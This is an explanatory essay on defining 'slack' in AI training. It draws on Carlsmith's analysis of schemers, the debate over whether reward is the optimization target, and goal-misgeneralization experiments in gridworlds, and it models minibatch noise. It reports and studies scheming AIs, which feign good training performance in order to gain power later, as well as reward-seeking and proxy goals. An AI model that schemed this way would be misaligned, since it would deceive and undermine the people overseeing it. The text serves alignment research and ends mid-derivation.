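# Defining slack in training: loss gaps, optimization noise, basin volume and effective updates

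## What slack in training means and what a definition has to do

Slack in training is how far a training process lets AI models fall short of the best score they are capable of. A process with little slack yields models that earn nearly all the reward they could, while one with a lot of slack also yields models that earn less, for instance because they pursue a goal that only partly matches what earns reward. The term comes up in AI safety arguments about which goals an AI system will learn. Many of these arguments rest on small differences in score between possible goals, so their force depends on how sensitive training is to such differences.

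### How training changes a network

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts the parameters step by step so that the network's outputs score better. A language model starts with pre-training, in which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) of existing text. The loss measures how badly it did: the less probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, the higher the loss. The gradient lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter rises. One training step moves each parameter a short way against its own slope:

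new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the length of the step.

Each example in the data has its own gradient, called the per-example gradient, and these gradients differ. A legal contract and a poem, for instance, move the parameters in different directions. The average of all the per-example gradients gives the direction that lowers the average loss, but computing it would take a pass through the whole dataset for a single step. Training programs instead use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which averages the gradients over a small random sample, or minibatch. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) splits each SGD update into a drift term, which follows the full-data gradient, and a noise term, which comes from the random sampling. The learning rate multiplies both terms.

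The covariance of the per-example gradients describes that noise. Write gᵢ for the gradient of example i and ḡ for the average gradient. The covariance matrix is the average, over all examples, of

(gᵢ − ḡ)(gᵢ − ḡ)ᵀ

Its diagonal entries give the variance of the slope along each parameter, and its other entries show which slopes vary together. For a minibatch of b independently drawn examples, the noise covariance is this matrix divided by b. If the program draws the batch without replacement from n examples, the covariance is also multiplied by 1 − (b − 1)/(n − 1) (*Mini-Batch Covariance, Diffusion Limits, and Oracle Complexity in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2026). This factor is zero when the batch is the entire dataset. The noise therefore depends on how the program forms its batches and how much the slopes vary between examples.

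Suppose the average slope along one parameter is 0.1, and the slopes of single examples have a standard deviation of 2. A minibatch of 100 examples then gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.2, twice the slope itself, and about three updates in ten move the parameter the wrong way. This example is mild, since according to *DOME* (2025) the noise is much larger than the average gradient when minibatches are small relative to the dataset. Training still works because over many updates the errors largely cancel, while the movement due to the average slope adds up.

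After pre-training, developers usually train a language model further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, a program or a human rater scores the attempt, and the score is the reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard objective, the expected total reward J over attempts that the model itself generates, and its gradient:

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Gₜ ]

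Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the model gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and Gₜ is the reward that follows. For a language model, an action is the choice of a token. The update raises the probability of each action in proportion to the reward that followed it, and uses only actions the model took. RL also adds a source of noise, because the result depends on which attempts the model happened to make as well as which tasks were in the batch.

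### Carlsmith's account

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the idea of slack in November 2023, in *On “slack” in training*, a section of his report *Scheming AIs*. The report examines whether advanced AI systems will perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith calls such systems schemers. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% if ordinary methods are used to train a goal-directed, somewhat better than human system that understands its own training. He uses "reward" loosely, for any feedback signal from which the training process computes gradients, so his account covers pre-training loss as well as RL.

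Carlsmith uses "slack" to describe how relentlessly training pushes a model toward maximum reward, with less slack meaning a harder push. If a certain kind of model would earn less than it is able to, that is a strong reason to think training will not produce it when slack is low, but a weak one when slack is high, so high slack leaves a wider range of models plausible. Carlsmith compares two firms. One, a financial firm, fires anyone who falls behind in generating profit, so the people who remain care intensely about profit, or about what their supervisors take for profit. At the other, employees drink martinis at lunch and follow projects loosely related to the business, and they need to bring in some money only some of the time.

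The difference matters for proxy goals, which lead to the same behavior as the intended goal in most but not all training situations. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to help people with science acquires a general drive of curiosity. Curiosity will sometimes lead the model away from the most helpful action and reduce its reward. Training probably removes the drive if there is little slack, but the drive may survive if there is more.

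Carlsmith says that he has no great way of making the distinction much more precise, and that thinking in these terms may turn out to be misleading. Still, pre-training looks to him, "naively", like a lower-slack regime than RL fine-tuning, and he guesses that developers may be able to control slack, for example by training longer and on more data.

The amount of information each method supplies gives some support to the guess about pre-training. Pre-training text provides a target at every token. In RL, as *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) calculates, k attempts at one prompt with a pass-or-fail reward carry at most k bits of relevant information. *SPEED-RL* (2025) points out that the gradient from a prompt is exactly zero when the model passes it every time or fails it every time, because the training method it studies works from differences in reward between attempts. So if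 two goals both lead to a pass on every attempt at a prompt, training on that prompt doesn't push the model toward or away from either goal.

But *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* also argues that the few bits RL supplies are all about reward, and that over repeated attempts the part of the signal that correlates with reward accumulates while the rest cancels. Supervised training on text doesn't separate the two, so it absorbs useful structure together with irrelevant detail. Bits per example therefore aren't enough to determine which stage has more slack. That also depends on how many examples each stage uses and how many of them are relevant to the goals in question.

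If developers can control slack, Carlsmith leans toward wanting less of it, because they can then be more confident about what kind of model training will produce. He is wary of people who accept that the reward will sometimes favor dishonest answers but count on slack to give them an honest model anyway. Slack allows a model to depart from maximum reward, but that alone is no reason to expect it to depart toward honesty. He allows that a policy such as "just be honest" might have another advantage, such as simplicity.

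### Two small numbers

The definition matters later in the report, where Carlsmith weighs two arguments about scheming against each other. The argument against scheming is that a schemer must do extra reasoning before it tries to earn reward, to get from its long-term goal to the conclusion that doing well in training serves that goal. Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input, and he supposes that this reasoning takes at least ten of them. On those assumptions, it uses around 0.1% of the computation that could have gone into earning reward.

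The argument in favor of schemers is that they can have simpler goals. Many goals lead to scheming, so training could settle on one that takes few parameters to represent. Carlsmith estimates that representing a concept like honesty, or pointing to it, takes at most a million parameters in a trillion-parameter model, or 0.0001% of the total. Without further argument, it would seem strange to him for a saving of 0.0001% in parameters to outweigh a loss of 0.1% in computation, so he concludes that the comparison favors non-schemers.

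He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". It could fail if a model does the scheming-related reasoning in parallel with useful work, or stores the conclusion and skips the reasoning next time. The calculation also assumes a network that answers in a single pass, which is a poor fit for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. And because one percentage is a share of computation and the other a share of parameters, comparing their importance to training requires working out how much the loss would change if the model had 0.1% less computation, and how much if it had 0.0001% fewer parameters.

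Carlsmith raises a more basic doubt, that both effects may be too small to influence the outcome of training. He writes that they "could easily be in the noise" relative to factors such as how large a scratchpad the developers give the model or how early they stop training. If so, neither argument is much help in predicting whether a schemer will emerge, and one is left with one's prior view. Carlsmith uses "noise" loosely here, but engineers can compute minibatch noise. They can also compute the loss gap, which is the difference in average loss between two models, once they have both models to test.

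### When two goals score exactly alike

A lack of slack does not guarantee that a model learns the intended goal. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, and coins are the only gold things in its training environments. A model that pursues gold coins and a model that pursues gold things in general will behave identically there and earn the same reward. Carlsmith points out that training could produce either one, however hard it pushes toward maximum reward. High slack would also allow models that collect fewer coins, such as one that sometimes goes after red things or one that wastes time thinking before it moves.

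Increasing the pressure has no effect here because the loss gap is zero, so the developers need different data. If they add situations in which a gold cupcake is easier to reach than a gold coin, and reward only the coin, the model that wants gold things in general starts to lose reward. Carlsmith calls this mundane adversarial training. Each such situation is a distinguishing episode, meaning one in which two candidate motivations, or candidates for short, lead to different behavior and different scores.

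Slack matters again once some episodes distinguish between the goals. If the cupcake appears in one episode out of every thousand, and the model gets one fewer coin when it goes after it, the average gap in reward is 0.001 coins per episode. The choice of data created that gap, and the degree of slack determines whether training acts on it. When a model turns out to have the wrong goal, the cause could be the data or the slack, and the remedies differ. More training on the same data would not help if the gap were zero, but it might if the gap were small.

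### Whether a better score is a reason to expect a model

The dispute behind the term is older than Carlsmith's report. Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that RL will not, in general, produce agents whose main aim is reward. He wrote that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it, and those computations may have been about putting trash in a bin. He also rejected the inference from "training selects for reward" to "the model will want reward". If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for getting reward. This is the same ambiguity as in the gold-coin problem, used here as an argument against expecting reward-seekers.

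Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had helped develop RL from human feedback, was not persuaded. He answered that if model A gets a lower loss than model B, that is a strong, mechanistic reason to expect gradient descent to learn A. The shape of the loss surface may complicate this, and he granted that the claim is not a theorem, but he thought the lower loss was still a reason to expect A. He also expected a sophisticated model that picks actions for the reward they bring to outperform one that merely tries to complete the task.

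Turner replied that Christiano had explained why an outcome ought to happen without tracing what would cause it. He added that supervised learning supplies exact gradients toward the desired output, while RL does not. Elsewhere in the discussion, he complained that people draw enormous conclusions from selection arguments without considering how strong the selection is, how it works, how large the network is or how long training lasts. In his example, a gunsmith who knows natural selection but no biology reasons that wolves will evolve sniper rifles because a wolf with a rifle would have a great advantage over other wolves. The gunsmith is right about the advantage, but no series of mutations would produce the rifle. Turner allowed that an argument need not identify the mechanism if the trait already varies within the population under selection, because some mechanism for it must then exist.

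Christiano's argument and Turner's objection are easier to reconcile than the exchange suggests. A lower loss indicates which candidate training favors, but not how strongly. If A's loss is lower than B's by one part in a billion, Christiano's argument still favors A but predicts almost nothing. A measure of slack would show how strongly training favors A. It would not answer the gunsmith example, in which wolves have no route to the rifle however strong the selection, because it can only compare candidates that training could reach.

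Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, included both considerations in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in December 2025. They model an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence the AI's actions. These patterns gain or lose influence during training. A pattern's fitness is the degree to which the behavior it causes leads to the pattern being selected. Fitness is "a crucial but not overriding factor" in their forecast, which also depends on a prior. The prior covers everything else that makes a pattern more or less likely, including what the model absorbed in pre-training, how simple the pattern is, and how much computation it needs.

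The analogy is with Bayesian inference, in which one multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the strength of the evidence. Suppose the prior odds are 20 to 1 against candidate A, and A scores a little better than B. If that advantage multiplies A's odds by 5, B is still favored 4 to 1, but if it multiplies them by 200, A is favored 10 to 1. The question about slack is how large a multiplier a given advantage in score produces. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge in a footnote that the analogy has limits, because enough selection eventually overrides some of these priors, such as habits from pre-training, and leaves others in place.

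Their model also shows why slack can help developers. If the reward is flawed, so that disobeying an instruction sometimes scores higher, an AI with the intended motivation scores below the maximum and needs either slack or a favorable prior to survive. In their simplest setup, at least three other kinds of AI can reach the maximum: one that seeks reward or something close to it, a schemer, and a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce the rewarded behavior. These three tie, so which of them training produces depends on the prior.

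A definition of slack may still need more than the score at the end of training. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or does not, and both routes can eventually reach a perfect score. One can still crowd out the other because it starts with more skill or improves faster. The essay describes several of its assumptions as strong and unrealistic, and its results come from equations and simulations, not from training a language model. Even so, it gives a clear case where the final loss gap is zero but the outcome is far from random. Relatedly, *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026), from the research group Geodesic, shows that the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it happens to try at the start.

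### Four tests for a definition

A definition of slack has to specify which models it compares. "This training run has a lot of slack" is incomplete, because the same run might reliably remove a model that wastes half its time but not select against one that spends 0.1% of its computation on scheming.

A definition of slack needs units. A loss gap is measured in loss per token or reward per episode, and whatever it has to exceed must be in the same units, or the two must form a ratio in which the units cancel. Shares of computation and shares of parameters have to be converted into differences in loss or reward before anyone can compare them with the noise.

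A definition must make slack measurable, on a real run or at least on a small copy of one. Developers can record losses, rewards, gradients, batch sizes and learning rates. The loss gap is harder to measure because it requires two models, or two good imitations, that differ in motivation and little else.

A definition of slack must also let us predict, before the run ends, which candidate will win or at what odds. Calling a regime high-slack because it produced a low-scoring model doesn't explain why it produced that model. In the gold-coin environment, the scores tie, so a good definition should base the prediction only on the prior and the path of training. Where the scores differ, it should specify how large the difference must be to overturn a prior of 20 to 1.

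## A loss gap within a fixed tolerance: the cheese-in-the-corner experiments

The simplest way to make slack precise is to give training a fixed tolerance. A policy is any rule for choosing actions, and its expected return V(π) is the total reward it earns on average. Suppose that training can end with any policy π for which

V(π) ≥ best possible V − ε

and with no other. The number ε is the tolerance, and a larger ε means more slack. If returns run from 0 to 1, the best policy earns 1 and ε is 0.02, then training might produce a policy that earns 0.985 but not one that earns 0.97. The tolerance and the shortfall are both amounts of return, so anyone who knows the two numbers can compare them directly.

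Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use this definition to study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but applies them to the wrong goal. They assume ε because training has finite optimization power and won't always find the exact optimum. Noise in the updates is one plausible reason for that, but they don't derive ε from the details of training.

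### Levels that distinguish two goals

In the leading example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The true goal is to reach the cheese, which earns the mouse reward, and the proxy goal is to reach the corner. Each maze, with its walls, starting point and cheese position, is called a level.

A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. A maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is distinguishing, for a chosen amount C, if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best return under the true goal. For example, if the cheese is somewhere else, a mouse pursuing the proxy goal can go to the corner and sit there until time runs out.

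The words "at least one" matter because another corner-seeking mouse might run into the cheese on its way. When C is above zero, some levels fit neither definition, because following the proxy goal loses something there, but no more than C. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave such levels out of their theorem. In their setting, a fraction α of the training levels are distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. In deployment, a larger fraction β are distinguishing. The worrying case is α close to 0 and β close to 1.

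### The theorem and its proof

The theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, some policy is within the tolerance in training, but in deployment it pursues the proxy goal perfectly and falls more than βC short of the best true return.

The proof constructs such a policy. The policy can observe which level it is in, so its behavior in one level doesn't constrain its behavior in another. In each distinguishing level, it acts in a way that is optimal for the proxy goal but loses more than C under the true goal. Such behavior exists by the definition of a distinguishing level. In every other level, it acts in any way that is optimal for the proxy goal.

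In training, this policy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels, because whatever is optimal for the proxy goal there is also optimal for the true goal. On a distinguishing level it loses at most 1, because its return is at least 0 and the best return is at most 1. Distinguishing levels make up a fraction α of the training levels, so the average loss is at most α. Since α is no larger than ε, the policy is within the training tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than C on a fraction β of the levels, so its average loss is more than βC.

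With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the policy gives up at most 0.01 in training, which is within the tolerance, and more than 0.45 in deployment.

The condition α ≤ ε is sufficient but not necessary, because the proof assumes the largest loss a level allows. If a proxy-seeking policy loses L on the average distinguishing level, its loss gap to the best policy is αL, so it is within the tolerance whenever αL ≤ ε. With ε = 0.02 and L = 0.25, this holds for α up to 0.08. A policy that loses more than C on every distinguishing level is ruled out once αC reaches ε, but a mouse that misses the cheese only in a few unusual places could still be within the tolerance.

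The policy that always finds the cheese is also within the tolerance, whatever ε is. The theorem does not imply that the corner-seeker is more likely than the cheese-seeker. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they characterize the possibility of misgeneralization and do not model inductive bias, which is the tendency of a network and its training method to favor some solutions over others.

### Three gridworlds

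An earlier experiment had suggested that a small share of distinguishing levels could be enough. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then put it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels improved the result greatly, and larger shares improved it further. They tested no share between zero and 2%, so the experiment puts an upper limit on the share CoinRun needs but doesn't locate the threshold.

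Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for the threshold by varying α from 0.00001 to 0.1. They also tested 0 and 1 for comparison. They built three worlds on a 13 × 13 grid with randomly placed walls. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy goal is to reach the corner. In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either the cheese or the dish. In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns reward for opening chests, each of which uses up one key. Most levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so a mouse that prioritizes collecting keys does nearly the right thing. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, where the same mouse wastes time on keys it doesn't need.

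The researchers trained the agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RL method that limits how far each update can change the agent's behavior. Ordinary training used domain randomization, which draws fresh levels from the fixed mixture every round. They repeated each setting with several random seeds and tested the finished agents on 256 distinguishing levels.

| World | Seeds | Training steps per run | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
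|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | 8 | 200 million | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | 3 | 200 million | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 5 | 400 million | about 10% |

Below these shares, the agents' return on distinguishing levels fell. Agents that had not learned to navigate mazes would also score badly there, so the researchers checked two other scores. The agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels, and they scored highly on distinguishing levels when judged by the proxy goal, so they could navigate but went to the wrong place.

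The thresholds are approximate because Cheese in the Corner tested shares about a factor of three apart and used only three seeds. Still, the tenfold difference between the two cheese worlds is too large to be explained by the spacing of the tests.

### Longer training

If the tolerance reflects unfinished optimization, more training should reduce it. The researchers tested this in Cheese on a Dish, where ordinary training had done best, by extending the runs from 200 million steps to 1,500 million. With 0.1% distinguishing levels, the agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past 200 million steps. With smaller shares, the extra training helped less, and even after 1,500 million steps ordinary training did not match what most of the regret-based methods described below achieve in 200 million.

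The total number of distinguishing levels an agent meets may explain part of this. If episodes of both kinds take equally long, a run of 1,500 million steps at 0.1% contains about 1.5 million steps in distinguishing levels, close to the 2 million in a run of 200 million steps at 1%. But a similar total doesn't hold for Cheese in the Corner, where 10% of 200 million steps is 20 million.

ε falls as the run gets longer, so it can't be a property of the algorithm alone. That isn't a serious problem by itself, because one could define a tolerance for each run length. The fall in ε fits Carlsmith's guess that developers can reduce slack by training longer, though the diminishing returns suggest that dealing with very rare distinguishing levels this way would take a lot of extra training.

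### Frequent levels with small losses

The loss gap αL can be small because distinguishing levels are rare or because the proxy goal adds little loss in each one. Langosco and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the second case. They trained a mouse agent in mazes where the cheese was at a random place within a square region in one corner, and varied the region's size. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

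The cheese in these mazes was often away from the exact corner, so distinguishing levels were common. But a mouse that heads for the corner region and then looks around for the cheese may lose very little return. The study's discount rate shrinks a reward by 0.1% for every step of delay, so a ten-step detour reduces the return by about 1%. A policy like this can have a tiny loss gap even if every level is distinguishing.

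A similar change was enough in CoinRun. When Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it, possibly because an agent that runs straight to the end can miss a coin and lose the whole reward instead of a few steps' worth.

In Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made distinguishing levels rare, between 0.03% and 1% of all levels, and placed the cheese in those levels within a square around the corner. Ordinary training did badly for every size of square, as expected, since in this world it needs about 10% distinguishing levels even when the cheese can be anywhere.

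### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Developers can also keep the tolerance fixed and enlarge the loss gap. A policy's regret in a level is the best return available there minus the return the policy earns. Under minimax expected regret, the best policy is the one with the lowest expected regret on its own worst-case mixture of levels. If the mouse ignores cheese, an adversary choosing that mixture would present only mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

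Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this objective rules out the proxy-seeker of the first theorem. Since the policy can see the level, a single policy can be optimal in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, including the deployment mixture, so its return in deployment is within ε of the best.

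Both theorems use the same tolerance but apply it to different averages. In ordinary training, a loss of 0.5 on 1% of the levels lowers the average return by only 0.005, but the full 0.5 counts when the adversary chooses the levels. In Carlsmith's terms, the adversary does mundane adversarial training without anyone having to think of the gold cupcake.

Real training programs can only approximate the adversary. One method, robust prioritized level replay, draws new levels from the ordinary mixture, estimates the agent's regret on each, keeps those with the highest regret in a store of 4,096, and trains the agent only on stored levels. A second method, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of stored levels, for example by moving walls. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could produce more distinguishing levels from those already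 in the store.

In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training failed when 1% of the levels in the mixture were distinguishing, but every version of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese. ACCEL worked in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to 0.001%, when the researchers gave it exact regret values. The regret-based runs used the same number of steps to update the agent as the ordinary runs, but took about twice as long (roughly 80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese worlds) because they needed extra play to estimate regret.

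Regret is a better criterion than low return for choosing levels here, because an impossible maze has low return but zero regret, since no policy could do better. When the researchers had the adversary look for levels with the lowest return, around 80% of the levels it stored were mazes in which the mouse could not reach the cheese, compared with about 18% in the ordinary non-distinguishing mixture. The agents learned little even on ordinary levels.

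### Where the regret-based methods fail

An adversary can only replay levels that it has found. As distinguishing levels became rarer in the mixture, they became rarer in the store too, and most versions eventually failed. When the mixture contained none, the main form of ACCEL had none to copy. A variant whose edits could move the cheese freely still succeeded, but the researchers had to design edits that could produce distinguishing levels.

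The estimate of regret can also be wrong. The researchers calculated exact regret using an algorithm that solves each maze, but developers will rarely have such an algorithm for a realistic task. The practical substitute treats the highest return the agent has ever earned in a level as the highest possible. In Keys and Chests, distinguishing levels have few chests, so the agent seldom earns a high return in them by luck, and the estimated regret is too low. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training, and its adversary did not raise the share of distinguishing levels.

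When the agent can't see everything about a level, two levels might look identical but require different actions, so no policy can avoid all regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) explain in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once the agent reaches the lowest bound on regret, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall further. Learning then stagnates, although the agent could still improve on other levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore weaken their guarantee for such environments.

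Their theory also depends on the reward being correct in the distinguishing levels. If the reward there favors the wrong behavior, training on those levels more often reinforces that behavior. This matters for the cases that worry Carlsmith, in which the reward sometimes favors a dishonest answer.

### One tolerance does not fit the results

The tolerance definition correctly predicts the direction of several effects. Agents did better with more distinguishing levels, with longer training, and usually with an adversary that replayed the levels where they fell short. More distinguishing levels and the adversary both enlarge the loss gap, while longer training reduces ε if the researchers' interpretation is right.

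The definition is much worse at explaining the size of the effects. The two cheese worlds shared an algorithm, a learning rate and a run length. In both, the reward for reaching the cheese is between about 0.88 and 1 after discounting, and a mouse that misses it gets nothing. If ε were the same in both worlds, the thresholds could differ tenfold only if the proxy goal lost a tenth as much reward per distinguishing level in Cheese in the Corner as in the other world. The corner-seeking mouse would then have to find the cheese by accident in about nine mazes out of ten, and its measured returns are too low for that. Keys and Chests is a poorer comparison because its runs were longer, one of its training settings was different, and the proxy goal there loses reward mostly through delay.

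An experiment within a single world is even stronger evidence against a fixed tolerance. The agent in Cheese on a Dish sees the maze as a stack of grids. In the main experiments, one grid marked the cheese and six identical grids marked the dish, which the researchers had done to make the dish easier to learn about. With a single dish grid, ordinary training was fairly robust even at small α, and with more copies the agent became much more likely to pursue the dish. The copies don't affect the rewards, the mazes or the return that either goal earns, so the loss gap between the two goals stayed the same while the outcome changed. A tolerance that depends only on the algorithm can't explain that difference. The copies changed the prior, meaning how easily the network comes to rely on the dish.

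The prior also determines the outcome when there is no loss gap, as in the gold-coin problem. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Both "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" are admissible even at a tolerance of zero. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding the times when the red line was in its way. Predicting that number requires an account of which admissible policy is easier to learn.

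Measuring ε is harder than the formula suggests. The gap between a trained agent's return and the best possible return is an unreliable estimate, because an agent that pursues the cheese but takes some wrong turns also falls short. If such an agent loses 0.03 through clumsy navigation, training might still correct a wrong goal that loses 0.03, since the goal may be easier to fix than the wrong turns. Carlsmith's notion of slack instead compares a model with the best it could do given its capabilities. Another way to estimate ε is from the share of distinguishing levels at which misgeneralization stops, as in these experiments, but this requires running the training many times first, and the estimate may be off by a factor of ten in the next maze.

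## A loss gap smaller than minibatch noise

A small loss gap can disappear in the noise of a single minibatch. This suggests measuring slack by comparing the two:

ratio = loss gap ÷ standard deviation of the gap as measured on one minibatch

By this definition, training has slack between two candidates when the ratio is below 1. Whether it does can depend on which noise goes in the denominator, because that choice can change the ratio for a single pair by a factor of 80.

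### Both candidates on the same episodes

If a cupcake appears in a fraction α of the episodes in the gold-coin environment, a model that pursues coins scores C more in those episodes than a model that pursues gold things in general. The two score the same in all other episodes, so the average gap is αC.

Suppose both models play the same B episodes. Their scores differ by C or by zero in each episode, and this difference has variance α(1 − α)C². Averaging over B independent episodes divides the variance by B, which gives

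paired ratio = αC ÷ [C √(α(1 − α)/B)] ≈ √(αB)

when α is small. C cancels because a larger C raises the gap and the noise equally. What remains is the square root of αB, the expected number of distinguishing episodes in a batch.

As a running example, let α = 0.001, C = 0.2 and B = 512. The gap is 0.0002, a batch contains about 0.5 cupcake episodes on average, and the paired ratio is about 0.72. If the noise were bell-shaped, 24% of batches would favor the wrong model at that ratio. Here none do, because about 60% of batches contain no cupcake and favor neither model, and the other 40% favor the coin-seeker.

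C cancels only if the loss difference is the same in every distinguishing episode. If it varies around an average of C with a standard deviation of 2C, so that the gold-seeker sometimes does better, the ratio falls to about 0.32. At the other extreme, a model might lose exactly 0.0002 in every episode, for example by thinking before it moves. The loss gap is the same as in the cupcake case, but there is no paired noise, so the difference shows up in every batch. A fixed tolerance treats these two cases alike because it depends only on the average loss.

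### Each candidate on its own episodes

Rewards also vary for reasons that have nothing to do with the two goals. Some levels are harder than others, and some attempts are lucky. Write v for the standard deviation of the reward due to such causes. If the models play different episodes, this variation doesn't cancel. The average over a batch has a standard deviation of v/√B, so

unpaired ratio = αC√B ÷ v

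A reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has v = 0.5. In the running example, the noise in a batch average is then about 0.022, which is 110 times the gap, so the ratio is about 0.009. This assumes that the other model's average is known exactly. If each model plays 512 episodes, the noise is √2 times larger and the ratio is about 0.006. The gold-seeker then has the higher average in roughly 49.7% of comparisons.

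In the unpaired case, halving C halves the ratio. Reaching a ratio of 1 requires a batch of 1,000 episodes with pairing and 6.25 million without.

Most real comparisons are somewhere in between. If pairing removes some of the unrelated variation but leaves a standard deviation of w per episode, the ratio is approximately αC√B ÷ √(αC² + w²). In the running example, this gives:

| Remaining unrelated variation (w) | Ratio |
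|---|---|
| 0 | 0.72 |
| 0.005 | 0.56 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.009 |

Reducing w from 0.5 to 0.05 removes 99% of the unrelated variance, but the ratio is still only an eighth of the fully paired value.

### Supervised learning, policy gradients and baselines

Supervised learning is close to the paired case. The examples in a batch have fixed targets, and the gradient measures how small parameter changes affect the loss on those same examples. A legal contract that is hard to predict is hard for both candidates, so most of the difficulty cancels in the comparison. The pairing is imperfect because two real networks would also differ slightly on tokens unrelated to their goals. If these incidental differences have a standard deviation of 0.05 per example, the ratio is 0.09 instead of 0.72.

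Policy-gradient training, the kind of RL described earlier, is closer to the unpaired case, because everything that affects the reward also affects the update. If a level is easy, the model gets a high reward, which reinforces whatever it did there, including a pointless detour.

Developers reduce this noise by subtracting a baseline, usually an estimate of the reward the model could expect on that task. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the reason that this doesn't bias the update. For a baseline b(s) that depends on the situation s but not on the action,

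E[ b(s) ∇log π(a | s) ] = b(s) Σₐ ∇π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so the baseline term averages to zero for any baseline b(s). A well-chosen baseline can still remove much of the variance of the gradient estimate. PPO trains an additional network to estimate the baseline (*U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, 2026).

If the model passes half of its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, the total variance of the reward is 0.25, so v = 0.5. A baseline equal to each task's pass rate removes the differences between tasks and leaves a variance of 0.09, or v = 0.3. This raises the ratio in the running example from 0.009 to 0.015. With pass rates of 99% and 1%, the ratio would rise to about 0.045. Even a perfect baseline of this kind doesn't remove the randomness of each attempt, so it moves policy-gradient training closer to the paired case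 but still leaves a large gap.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models, has the model attempt the same prompt several times and uses the group's average reward as the baseline. A leave-one-out variant averages only the other attempts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that an average over a small group is noisy. With eight attempts, the leave-one-out baseline makes the variance one-seventh higher than a perfect baseline would. In conversations with many turns, the group average also doesn't account for how well the conversation is going at each point, and *SocialRL* (2026) derives the resulting extra variance.

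Groups do provide some pairing. If one attempt goes for the coin and another attempt at the same level goes for the cupcake, the level's difficulty cancels when the two are compared.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, measured how noisy the two kinds of training are. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on mathematics problems and divided the squared length of the average gradient by the total variance of the minibatch gradient. GRPO had a much lower signal-to-noise ratio than supervised fine-tuning throughout training. They also derived how many times lower it should be:

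‖s‖² ÷ (κ‖Δ‖²)

Here s is the average gradient of a token's log-probability on the supervised data, and Δ is the difference between the average gradients of successful and failed attempts. For large groups, κ is about p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. GRPO's signal therefore shrinks when problems are very easy or very hard, and when successful attempts look much like failed ones. With a pass rate of 5% and groups of eight, about two thirds of the groups contain no success.

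The derivation assumes that the gradients of different tokens are uncorrelated, and the experiment covers one small model. The results give some support to Carlsmith's guess that RL fine-tuning has more slack than pre-training, although the comparison was with supervised fine-tuning rather than pre-training. A larger problem is that Fan and colleagues measured the noise in whole gradients, which can differ greatly from the noise that matters for two particular goals.

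### The direction from one candidate to the other

Training changes parameters step by step, so the ratio also needs a version for gradients. Let θ₁ be the parameters of the coin-seeker and θ₂ those of the gold-seeker. Let d be the distance between them, and u the direction from θ₂ to θ₁, with length 1. For any example i, the difference in loss is the total of the slopes along the line that joins them:

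ℓᵢ(θ₂) − ℓᵢ(θ₁) = −∫₀ᵈ u · ∇ℓᵢ(θ₂ + su) ds

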